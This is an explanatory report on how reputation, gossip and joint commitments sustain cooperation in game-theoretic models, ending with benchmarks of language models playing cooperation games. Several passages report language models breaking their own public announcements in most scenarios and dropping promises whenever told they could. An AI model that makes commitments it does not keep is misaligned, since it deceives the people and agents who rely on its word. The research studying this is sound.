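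Suppose agent A has skimped on a job for an honest buyer and now asks agent C, which has a good reputation, to clean a file. Under image scoring, C gets a bad reputation if it refuses. When C later needs help from agent D, D refuses and gets a bad reputation too. Bad reputations can keep spreading this way to agents that have only refused to help others with bad reputations. Under standing or stern judging, C's refusal counts as justified, so C keeps its good reputation and D helps it.

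The table shows what C earns from this decision and from its next turn as recipient, assuming everyone knows every reputation and the market continues. Simple standing is a version of standing in which the donor's earlier reputation has no effect.

| Assessment rule | C refuses A | C helps A |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Simple standing | 4 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Stern judging | 4 | −1 |

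If A had a good reputation, C would earn 3 by helping and 0 by refusing under all three rules. Only standing and stern judging make it profitable both to help honest agents and to refuse cheats.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every reputation rule that sustains cooperation. How a donor was judged could depend on the donor's action and on the donor's and recipient's reputations, which gives eight situations to judge. The donor's choice could depend on both reputations, which adds four situations and makes 4,096 possible rules in all. They found eight that work, now known as the leading eight (Schmid, 2021, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*).

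All eight rules share four principles, according to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Good players help each other and stay good. Any player that refuses to help a good player becomes bad. A good player can refuse to help a bad one and stay good, and a bad player can become good again by helping a good one. The rules differ only in how they judge three situations: a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing to help a bad recipient. Each situation can be judged good or bad, which gives eight possible rules.

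These rules tolerate many mistakes as long as everyone sees the same rating. Let a be the probability that the shared rating comes out the wrong way round. Helping a good recipient then leads to a good name with probability 1 − a and refusing leads to one with probability a, so under simple standing or stern judging cooperation is stable if

(1 − 2a)b > c.

With b = 4 and c = 1, cooperation can survive even if ratings are wrong up to 37.5 per cent of the time. Mistakes still reduce cooperation, because donors refuse to help agents wrongly given a bad name, but the loss is proportional to the error rate. If 5 per cent of ratings are wrong, 95 per cent of agents have a good name at any time and receive help.

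### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that reputations are public. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that, in effect, a central authority rates each action and everybody adopts the rating. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their model, each player keeps its own list of who is good and who is bad.

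One mistake can set off others. Suppose all agents apply the same rule and none tries to cheat. Everyone considers everyone else good, except that agent 1 has misread something and thinks agent 2 is bad. Agent 1 refuses to cooperate with agent 2 and regards this as justified. The bystanders still think well of agent 2, so they see the refusal as unjustified and mark agent 1 as bad. When one of them later refuses to cooperate with agent 1, agent 1 sees that refusal as unjustified too.

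Schmid's thesis, which reprints the study, analyzes what happens if no further mistakes occur. Only four of the eight rules are certain to bring the population back to full agreement. Under the other four, the population can split permanently into two camps that consider each other bad. Recovery can also be so slow that new mistakes occur before the old ones have disappeared.

The researchers then simulated markets in which mistakes kept occurring. In the first set of simulations, 30 players using one of the leading eight rules met 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 defectors over two million rounds. Bystanders saw 90 per cent of the actions, and anyone who saw an action misread it 5 per cent of the time. In the second set, where b = 5 and c = 1, 50 players could switch between the rule, unconditional cooperation and defection by copying those who earned more. New strategies rarely appeared.

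The table gives the donor's new reputation in each of the three disputed situations, then the results. The two columns on who seems good show the opinions of players using the rule in the first set, and the last column shows how common the rule was in the second set.

| Rule | Good helps bad | Bad helps bad | Bad refuses bad | Own kind seems good | Defectors seem good | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
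| L1, standing | good | good | bad | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | 90% | 31% | under 1% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 87% | 31% | under 1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 65% | 42% | under 1% |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | 86% | 5% | 24% |
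| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The four rules that almost disappeared are the ones that restore a bad player's good name for refusing to help another bad player, so defectors can earn good names by refusing each other. Stern judging does worst of the four because its users end up about as likely to rate anyone good as bad. If ratings were public, the same 5 per cent rate of mistakes would leave 95 per cent of its users in good standing. The rule called judging survives half the time, but only because its users consider everyone bad and never help, so they behave exactly like defectors.

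Consistent standing resists both rivals, but its users often come into conflict with one another. In simulations of consistent standing, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent. Standing and staying did better when players tried new strategies more often, because they could then coexist with unconditional cooperators for long periods. Defectors still occasionally invaded.

### Ways to restore agreement

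The players in these simulations never tell each other what they observed, so the conditions are probably harsher than in a real market. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction*, a 2018 news report on the study, mentions early numerical evidence from the same team that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. Public ratings do the most to prevent disagreement, because everyone sees the same rating even when it is wrong. Research by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, described in ASU News' *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* (2021), attributes the importance of reciprocity among humans partly to third parties who settle disputes about what happened.

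Gossip can help sustain cooperation without a central authority. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game in which players alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice. If only the two parties see what the donor did, self-interested players always defect. If the recipient can broadcast a message about it to everyone, cooperation becomes possible when β ≥ c/b, where β is the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next round. Helping costs c now and brings b a round later, so the threshold is again 0.25 in the running example. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because universal defection is still an equilibrium too.

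Schmid found that forgiveness, which works well in repeated games between the same two players, does not restore cooperation based on reputation. When players sometimes rated a bad action as good, they did so independently, which created new disagreements and reduced cooperation further. Occasionally helping a recipient with a bad reputation did less damage because everyone could see it, but the leading eight still failed to spread.

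Finer reputation scores worked better. Schmid let players add and subtract points according to one of the leading eight rules and treat a partner as good if its total reached a threshold. A single misreading then rarely changes whether a partner counts as good. Four of the eight rules achieved high cooperation this way, even with considerable noise. These four did not make it too easy for bad players to regain a good reputation.

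Generous scoring is a simpler rule that can also avoid the problem. A donor that helps always becomes good, and one that refuses becomes bad only some of the time. Without errors, the right chance of becoming bad is c/b, or one in four in the running example. A refusal then saves the donor 1 and reduces its expected benefit by a quarter of 4, which is also 1, whoever the recipient is. Agents therefore gain nothing by cheating, or by helping a cheat just to avoid a bad rating. The rating does not depend on the recipient's reputation, so a disagreement about one agent does not spread to others. But every strategy earns the same against this rule, so nothing stops other strategies from becoming more common by chance.

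Schmid also found that successful strategies used reports about third parties only when the reports were reliable enough, and otherwise relied on the player's own experience. A buyer that meets each seller only once has no past experience with that seller to rely on.

### Reputation in groups

When a job involves several agents, a donor has to decide what to do if its partners have different reputations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* using a three-player public goods game. Each player could contribute 1 unit to a shared pot, which was then multiplied by a factor R. Reputations were public, and the researchers looked for combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule that no rival strategy could invade.

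With R = 2 and error rates of 2 per cent, 656 such pairs sustained some cooperation. As R fell, cooperating became less rewarding, and the number dropped to 250 at R = 1.5 and 128 at R = 1.1. Those 128 pairs all followed a principle the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if all its partners are good, and a good player should not contribute if exactly one of them is bad.

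If good players stopped contributing only when all their partners were bad, a lone defector among cooperators would keep collecting its share of the pot. Players in a successful population rarely face several bad partners, so evolution barely constrains what they do when this happens, which is why as many as 128 variants survive. Games with four players gave a similar result.

The principle stops more joint projects in larger groups. If 5 per cent of agents have a bad reputation, a good agent that needs two partners will find that both have good reputations about 90 per cent of the time, but if it needs nine, all of them will have good reputations only 63 per cent of the time. Otherwise the project stops, even if the bad reputation was a mistake.

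Groups can also get stuck with bad reputations. With two players, reputations under a given rule always settle at the same level, whatever the starting point. With three, 12 of the 128 pairs have a tipping point, and if the share of good players starts below it, almost everybody ends up bad. Under these rules, a bad player can recover only when grouped with good players, if at all, and few good players are available once most are bad. The tipping point appeared only when observers were much more likely to mistake good players for bad than the reverse. A rating system may therefore benefit from some leniency when most of its members have poor records, although the same leniency makes defectors harder to detect when most members have good records.

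Wei and colleagues also asked two language models released in 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge actions in the three-player game, with 50 runs for each situation. They labelled the actions X and Y in the prompts to avoid loaded words. Both models generally approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the partners' reputations, which is close to image scoring. When the prompt described the common features of the leading eight, or explained that the aim was to resist free-riding, the models approved more often of withholding from bad partners, but still in only a minority of runs when exactly one partner was bad.

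The researchers call this overly forgiving, although it is harsh on an agent that refuses to work with a cheat. A marketplace that used such a model to write its ratings would reproduce the flaw in image scoring, because honest agents would have to serve cheats to keep their good reputations.

### What reputation needs

These models suggest four conditions for a market that relies on reputation:

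- Agents have to keep their identities. Newcomers to image scoring begin with a clean score, so an agent that can return under a new name leaves its bad record behind.
- Reports have to be honest. In Zhu and colleagues' game the recipient is the only witness apart from the donor, and cooperation collapses if recipients send false messages.
- Observers need shared standards. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that standard models give everyone the same assessment rule, although experiments show that people's rules differ. A follower of stern judging marks down an agent for helping a cheat and a follower of simple standing does not, so they disagree even if both saw everything correctly.
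- Agents need a future worth protecting. If everyone knows every reputation, the chance of another round, w, has to exceed 0.4 in the running example, and if q = 0.5 it has to exceed 0.67. If everybody knows which round is the last, self-interested players defect in it, and by the same reasoning in every round before it.

An agent that learns by trial and error must also connect its behaviour with these later rewards. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed single learning agents among partners that followed simple standing or stern judging. Agents trained with standard methods learned to treat every partner alike, because the reward for an action came late and depended on other players' opinions. Those trained with a method that calculated how each action affected later reputations earned 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. Agents that copy successful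 traders, as in the evolutionary models, avoid this difficulty.

Where the conditions hold, reputation requires no deposit or court. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* notes that internet commerce already relies largely on reputation systems. Ratings can also cover qualities that are hard to write into a contract, such as how tidy a customer file is or how easy a seller is to work with. A buyer that discovers bad work weeks later can still lower the seller's rating, whereas an escrow may already have paid out.

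Ratings still have to track quality. Suppose skimping leads to a bad name with probability p and careful work does so with probability f. Under simple standing or stern judging, an agent does better by working carefully when (p − f)b > c. In the running example, p has to exceed f by more than 0.25. A similar condition applies to agreements, but the parties can offset a poor evaluator by raising the compensation δ. A rating system cannot raise b, which depends on the value of the deals. It can only make a bad name last longer, which also prolongs the punishment of agents that received one by mistake.

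## Reputation for keeping commitments

Paid commitment works only if someone can make an agent that breaks its commitment pay compensation. Reputation doesn't require this enforcement, but observers who disagree about who deserves help can end up punishing honest agents. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025; first posted in 2023) combines commitment with reputation. Two players publicly promise each other to cooperate, and observers judge players by whether they keep such promises, but nobody enforces compensation.

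A promise does little for cooperation without a reputation for keeping it. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025) let players signal an intention to cooperate at no cost. Defectors dominated under most conditions when any player could meet any other, and signals helped only when players met the same neighbours on a grid. Language models also break free promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models, most of them from 2025, publicly announce their next move in a one-shot game. The models then chose a different move in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

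### Commit, act, assess

In each round of Krellner and Han's model, two random players meet and each decides whether to offer a commitment. The commitment forms only if both offer, in which case each pays the arrangement cost ε. The players then choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, and everyone assesses them. Cooperating under a commitment earns a good reputation and defecting earns a bad one, but reputations don't change if there was no commitment. Each observer independently mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, with probability e.

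A strategy combines one of three rules for committing with one of three rules for cooperating.

| | Never cooperates | Cooperates only under a commitment | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never commits** | Defector | Defector | Pure cooperator |
| **Commits with partners it considers good** | Selective faker | Upholder | Generous upholder |
| **Commits with everyone** | Naive faker | Trusting upholder | Naive cooperator |

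Krellner and Han propose the upholder strategy. Four other strategies are softer versions of it that cooperate without a commitment, commit with anyone, or do both. The remaining four are defectors and fake committers (fakers).

With b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.4, two upholders who trust each other earn 2.6 each. A faker that gets an upholder to commit earns 3.6 and leaves the upholder with −1.4, so the faker gains 1 more in that meeting than it would by keeping the commitment. Afterwards, only observers who misread the deal still trust the faker. If e is 1 per cent, fakers average about 0.04 per meeting with upholders, while upholders average 2.55 with one another.

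Both sides must have something to offer, as in the data-cleaning deal. If only one player can help, that player gains nothing from a commitment. Krellner and Han suggest that the scheme could still work if the players promise to help each other before they know which of them will need help, as countries do in a defensive alliance.

### Why disagreements do not spread

In the earlier example, agent 1 wrongly thought agent 2 was bad and lost its own good reputation by refusing to cooperate. Under the new rule, agent 1 declines to commit and both agents defect, so they lose one profitable deal, but nobody's opinion changes. When agent 2 next keeps a commitment with another agent, agent 1 will probably observe this correctly and change its mind about agent 2.

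Observers now need to know only whether a commitment existed, which is public, and no longer need an opinion of the agent that was refused. An agent can also decide whether to enter a commitment, but not what bystanders think of its partner.

On average, therefore, a share 1 − e of observers will think well of a player that keeps its commitments, and a share e will think well of a faker. At an error rate of 5 per cent, these shares are 95 and 5 per cent. Krellner and Han confirmed this prediction in separate simulations of a million rounds, provided that at least three players kept track of reputations and distrusted players could still find partners. Under Staying, the most similar of the leading eight rules, users had a good reputation 86 per cent of the time at the same error rate, although bystanders in the Staying simulations also missed a tenth of the actions.

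Krellner and Han argue that commitments have to be joint, binding only when both players promise, though they did not simulate the alternatives. If a promise bound only the player who made it, a player could avoid being judged by never promising. If one player's promise bound both, a known cheat could pressure honest agents by offering them commitments they had good reason to refuse.

Being free to decline is also valuable when an agent's costs vary. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) describes a firm that learns privately before each sale whether good work will be cheap or expensive. Good work for a trusting customer earns the firm 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high. If costs are low 80 per cent of the time, a firm with a reputation for always doing good work averages 0.6. A firm with a reputation for keeping its word can average 0.8, because when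 costs are high it announces poor work and customers stay away.

A reputation for keeping promises can fail to benefit a firm if customers suspect that dishonest firms are the most likely to promise good work. Honest firms then stop promising it, which confirms the suspicion. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm avoids this problem if customers believe there is a small chance that the firm has no choice of quality, for example because a contractor is ill or an inspector is present. Honest firms then make every kind of announcement at least occasionally, so a promise of good work no longer suggests that a firm is dishonest.

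### How much cooperation evolves

Krellner and Han simulated 100 players, all initially defectors, over 100,000 steps. At each step, there was a 1 per cent chance that a random player would switch to a random strategy. Otherwise, one player compared its earnings with another's and used the rule described earlier, with s = 1, to decide whether to copy that player. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each combination of b and ε, with c fixed at 1 and, in the standard case, 1 per cent perception errors.

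Cooperation exceeded 70 per cent over nearly all of the region where b − 1 > ε, and came close to 90 per cent without errors. Outside that region, a commitment costs more than it brings in, and defectors and selective fakers prevail. Since each partner pays ε, the pair can spend up to 2(b − c) in total. The paid agreements of Han and colleagues have the same limit when both sides share the cost, so commitments without compensation do not need to be cheaper to arrange. Weaker imitation, rarer new strategies and more frequent errors all reduced cooperation but never eliminated it.

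More surprisingly, cooperation also declined when the benefit was very large compared with the arrangement cost, especially at an error rate of 5 per cent. The table helps to explain this by showing the chance that a single newcomer takes over a market of 100 players when ε = 1 and e is 1 per cent. A newcomer with no advantage would succeed 1 per cent of the time.

| Newcomer | Existing market | b = 5.5 | b = 9.5 |
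|---|---|---|---|
| Upholder | Defectors or fakers | 97% | 99.9% |
| Selective faker | Upholders | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Trusting upholder | Upholders | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Upholder | Trusting upholders | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| Selective faker | Trusting upholders | 87% | 87% |

Upholders easily displace defectors and fakers, but they occasionally distrust an honest partner by mistake and lose the deal. Trusting upholders never make this mistake, so in an honest market they earn about e(b − c − ε) more per meeting (0.035 at b = 5.5 and 0.075 at b = 9.5). As trusting upholders become more common, fakers find more victims and spread, and upholders can then return.

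A trusting upholder loses c + ε, or 2, whenever it meets a willing faker. Caution avoids this loss but wastes other deals, so it is worthwhile only when fakers make up more than about 1.7 per cent of the market at b = 5.5, or 3.6 per cent at b = 9.5. More valuable deals raise this threshold, and so does a lower arrangement cost. At b = 5.5, reducing ε from 1 to 0.25 raises it from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent.

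The cycle often stops halfway. Trusting upholders spread slowly, and the few remaining upholders can sometimes halt an invasion of fakers. At b = 5.5, upholders were by far the most common strategy, with some of the softer versions and a small share of selective fakers.

Krellner and Han therefore speculate that deliberately expensive commitments, such as lavish weddings, might support cooperation. Their players could not choose how much to spend, so the model does not show whether players who spent less would take over the population. In the model, players also lose less by being careless about partners when commitments are cheap. This is a concern for software agents, whose promises can cost almost nothing to record.

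### Is commitment a neglected explanation?

Aslıhan Akdeniz and Matthijs van Veelen argue that researchers studying the evolution of cooperation have largely overlooked commitment. Van Veelen explained in a 2021 post for Cambridge University Press that most models use prisoner's dilemmas and explain cooperation through repeated meetings or population structure, such as living among relatives. Other primates also meet repeatedly and live in similarly structured groups, so neither mechanism explains why humans cooperate so much more. The models also predict human behaviour poorly in other games.

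In the trust game, an investor can hand over, say, 3 units of money, which double to 6, and the recipient then decides how much to return. A selfish recipient would return nothing, so an investor who expects this keeps the money. If the investor knows that the recipient would feel bound to return 4, the investor can hand over the money and gain 1 unit, while the recipient gains 2. A recipient known to feel bound in this way therefore earns more than one known to be selfish, even though returning the money is a loss once the investor has paid. Akdeniz and van Veelen credit this idea to Robert Frank's 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* and consider it the key to human morality.

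Their argument requires that others can tell who is committed, at least some of the time. Otherwise, people who only appear committed do better than those who are. In Krellner and Han's model, upholders keep their word as a fixed habit, and observers learn from reputation who has the habit.

The philosopher Saira Khan puts more weight on reputation as a penalty. In *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, Khan (2025) defines a commitment as a signal, sent before a game, that makes following through relatively more profitable for the sender and leads the receiver to expect it. Breaking a promise must therefore bring a heavier penalty than the same act would without a promise. Khan cites experiments in which people judged wrongdoers more harshly if they had first condemned others for the same behaviour. Krellner and Han's rule is an extreme case, because defecting without a promise does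 not harm reputation. Khan does not think commitments have to be joint, since in large societies many are signals from one person to another.

The complaint of neglect applies more to the field as a whole than to the specialists who have modelled paid agreements since 2012. Van Veelen also doubts that more prisoner's dilemmas will solve the puzzle, yet Krellner and Han found an important role for commitment in that game. The comparison with other primates has no bearing on software, but the point about recognition does, because a buyer usually cannot inspect the model behind a seller and has to rely on the seller's record.

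### What a shared ledger could supply

Krellner and Han assume that everyone sees every deal and knows without error whether a commitment existed. If observers could be wrong about commitments, refusing a partner would become risky again, because an observer who mistakenly believed that agents 1 and 2 had committed would mark both as bad for defecting. Krellner and Han expect that such errors could reduce cooperation, but did not test how much.

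A shared ledger, a record that many parties can read and none can alter alone, could largely meet this requirement. Both agents would sign an entry before the deal, and an offer with only one signature would not count. The entry would also need to state what the signatures mean. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language models announce their moves in ten-round games. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting differences in earnings persisted throughout the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 62 per cent of its announcements in another.

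The record must also show when a commitment has ended. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models kept promises even after the other party had released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. Nearly all treated a promise as restored when a bystander told them to. An agent can avoid such errors by keeping its own ledger of promises and following a clear rule about who may release it from them.

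Two signatures on a ledger don't show whether the seller cleaned the file properly, and a ledger cannot show whether an operator has more than one identity. Players in the model begin with everyone's trust, so a faker that could take a new identity after every deal would earn 3.6 each time, compared with 2.6 for an honest trader. Distrusting all newcomers would not solve this, because a newcomer that cannot enter a commitment cannot build a good reputation. The model also immediately gives players who change strategy the typical reputation of their new strategy, so it leaves out sellers that build a good reputation and then start cheating.

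Agents that have wrongly lost everyone's trust face the same obstacle as newcomers. They can recover only if somebody commits with them despite their reputation. The trusting strategies that let fakers into commitments therefore also give honest agents a second chance, though honest players hardly ever need one in the model. With 50 observers and a 5 per cent error rate, a faker has about an 8 per cent chance of losing everyone's trust in any one commitment, while an honest player loses it only if all 50 observers make a mistake at once.

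This protection disappears if everybody reads the same verdict from a ledger. If 1 per cent of verdicts were wrong, an honest agent would lose everyone's trust after 100 commitments on average. Sharing the record of who committed prevents disagreements, but sharing the verdicts as well makes a single mistake much more damaging. A market that shared both would need a built-in way for distrusted agents to regain trust. Krellner and Han suggest giving credit for cooperation outside commitments, and the apology payments studied by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues might serve the same purpose. A distrusted agent could also offer enforceable compensation on its next few deals, so that partners would risk less by dealing with it.

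## Tests of contracts and reputation with language models

The strategies in the theory are fixed rules, but a language model has to work out what to do from a written description of the game, so it may fail to cooperate even where the theory allows it. The broadest test so far is CoopEval, the benchmark in which Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-shot games. It tests the same models on the same games under different mechanisms, which are rule changes, such as contracts and reputation, that should make cooperation worthwhile.

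### Six models and four games

The benchmark covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning before answering. All six date from 2024 or 2025. Each model received prompts to maximise its own points, with the actions labelled A0 and A1 so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence its choice. Each model made 8,586 decisions, for a total of more than 50,000.

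The models played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, as in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each player also gets 1 point whatever happens.
- In the public goods game, three players can each pay in 1, and the pot grows by half.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gains 2 more and the dearer one loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
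- In this version of the trust game, the investor and the recipient choose at the same time.

With repetition, a model played the same partner in every round, while with reputation it played a new partner each time and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. An extended version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done, and what their own partners had done. The chance of another round, w, was 0.8 in both cases. The games actually ran for 15 rounds, and the researchers weighted each round by the chance of reaching it.

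With these numbers, reputation can make defection unprofitable. A defector in the prisoner's dilemma saves 1, but it loses 2 if its next partner defects in response, which is an expected loss of 1.6. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism in the benchmark, given a high enough w and a long enough record where the mechanism relies on later rounds. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof does not determine what the models will do.

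### How the models made contracts

Each player first proposed a contract that attached a payment to each action. A positive number meant that whoever took the action would collect that sum from the other players, and a negative number meant that it would pay them. The players then approved as many proposals as they liked, and the software picked one at random from those with the most approvals. The contract took effect only if every player then signed it, in which case the software made the payments.

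Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes a defector pay its partner 2. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting still earns 1, because the two payments cancel out. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice, which matches the condition on δ from the theory of paid commitment when ε is zero.

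The models were good at writing such contracts. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, compared with 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. One good proposal is enough for the whole group if the others recognise it. The trust game was harder, and only Claude found a suitable contract more than two thirds of the time.

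Mediation used a similar process of proposals and votes. The winning proposal described a mediator that would play for anyone who delegated their move to it. A well-designed mediator cooperates if everyone delegates and defects otherwise, so nobody can exploit those who delegate.

### Contracts first, reputation last

The table shows the models' average earnings on a scale from universal defection (0) to full cooperation (1). The last column shows the average after selection changed the mix of models.

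| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | no result |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | no result |
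| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts had the best average and did well in every game. Mediation came second, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have helped them. Reputation's results depended heavily on the game. The short record came fairly close to contracts in the trust game but achieved almost nothing in the traveler's dilemma.

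Reputation did best in a fifth game, the stag hunt, which the averages leave out. In this game, cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates, so players need confidence in each other more than protection against cheating. Full cooperation earns 5 points, and the models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the short reputation record. GPT-4o and Qwen still had trouble cooperating under contracts, possibly because the contracts were too complicated for them.

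### Why the models made poor use of reputation

In two of the games, the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected or undercut their partners 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round, before any model had a record. They therefore often started with a bad reputation. When a model had just defected, its next partner defected against it 80 to 100 per cent of the time. A good record brought little reward, since the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record.

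The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 types of justification. Under every mechanism, the models cited their own earnings in most decisions, so they seem to have understood their goal. Under reputation, they also mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58 per cent of decisions, far more often than under any other mechanism. GPT-5.2 found some appeals to reciprocity in the repeated games and none in the reputation games.

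The extended record should have helped in theory, because it shows whether an agent defected against an honest partner or a cheat, which an observer needs to know under standing or stern judging. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information became clutter. A contract states the new incentives, whereas an agent reading histories has to infer future behavior from them and then decide how to respond. In the sample prompt for the extended record, one match between agents 9 and 10 appears four times in different branches, and the prompt does not indicate which defections were justified.

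Nearly two thirds of the gap between the two records comes from the trust game, so the evidence that more information does harm is weaker than the averages suggest. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round. The average score over the five combinations they tried was 0.44 with either record.

In the same tests, the score with the short record fell from 0.54 at w = 0.7 to 0.32 at w = 0.9, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring may explain part of this drop. The first round accounts for about 30 per cent of the score at w = 0.7 and about 20 per cent at w = 0.8, and the models were more willing to cooperate with partners that had no record. A higher w could therefore lower the score even if the models' behaviour did not change.

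### Selection among the models

To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran the replicator equation for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly, disappeared and the average score fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection instead brought the population close to full cooperation. Contracts no longer had a meaningful lead over repetition, so much of their initial advantage came from working better when some models were weak or erratic.

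Selection also corrected some one-sided contracts. In the public goods game, where full cooperation pays 1.5 and universal defection pays 1, Qwen averaged 1.78 in the even mix and Claude averaged 0.85. Contracts can move money between players, and Claude was sometimes too generous towards models that defected. After selection, Qwen averaged 1.47 and Claude 1.15, although Claude's results varied widely between runs.

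No such result exists for reputation. The calculation requires each model's earnings in different mixes of models, which the researchers could not work out because partners changed every round in the reputation games. One hint that selection might have helped is that GPT-4o earned the least of the six models in the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism and the most under both kinds of reputation record. A habit of cooperating may therefore have increased earnings under reputation. However, earnings in a single mix are not enough to determine where selection would lead.

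Which model selection favours can also depend on the size of the market. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of six agents that contributed to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of its target, there was a risk that everyone in the group would lose their savings. In a population of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least, because all six shared the same outcome and the smallest contributor kept the most. In a population of 30, where agents mixed at random, imitation favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. The replicator equation assumes a very large population, so CoopEval's scores near 1 may be too optimistic for a small market where agents work in groups.

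### What the comparison leaves out

Contracts in CoopEval cost nothing to arrange, and the software enforced them without error. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 1.84 points with contracts and 1.41 per round with the short reputation record. An arrangement cost of 0.44 points per player would cancel this difference even if nobody changed their behaviour, and a cost of about 0.07 would cancel the lead that contracts had over repetition. The theory suggests that such costs would also encourage free-riding, which the benchmark could not detect. The software also had an exact record of each player's actions, whereas the buyer of a cleaned customer file may need an evaluator to find out what was done.

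Reputation also benefited from an accurate record, which no agent could escape by taking a new identity. But the models had to interpret that record without a shared norm about what counts as good behaviour. Tewolde warns that this may have made reputation less effective, and that the results compare particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms.

### Gossip that carries a judgement

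Zhu and colleagues got a very different result when they tested eight language models in the donation game with gossip described earlier. The prompts described every agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. Recipients chose one of five tones for their messages about donors: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. All later partners could read the full log of messages.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated, while GPT-4o mini did so 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. With gossip, cooperation averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Each population consisted of copies of one model, and copies can cooperate even without an incentive. Huynh and colleagues found that four of their five models contributed even when there was no risk and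 contributing could not benefit them. Most of Zhu and colleagues' models, however, cooperated only when others could hear about it.

The models that reason before answering also responded to whether reputation had future value. When the prompt gave a fixed last round, they mostly defected despite the gossip, as the theory predicts, while some of the ordinary chat models kept cooperating. Lowering the discount factor β from its usual 0.99 tended to reduce cooperation.

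Several features of the design could explain why reputation did so much better here than in CoopEval. With β = 0.99, all future rounds together are worth 99 undiscounted rounds, while CoopEval's w = 0.8 gives an average of four further rounds. The greater weight on the future probably helped, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since raising w did not improve cooperation in CoopEval. The populations also differed, as CoopEval's models had to deal with unfamiliar and sometimes erratic partners.

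The most direct evidence suggests that the messages themselves supported cooperation. When the researchers replaced them with a bare 0 or 1 without saying which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Explaining the code helped, but several models still cooperated less than with full messages. Unlike a list of past moves, a gossip message includes the witness's opinion of what happened. This supports Tewolde's suspicion that CoopEval's reputation records needed a shared norm. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of record on the same mix of models, so this explanation is likely but not established.

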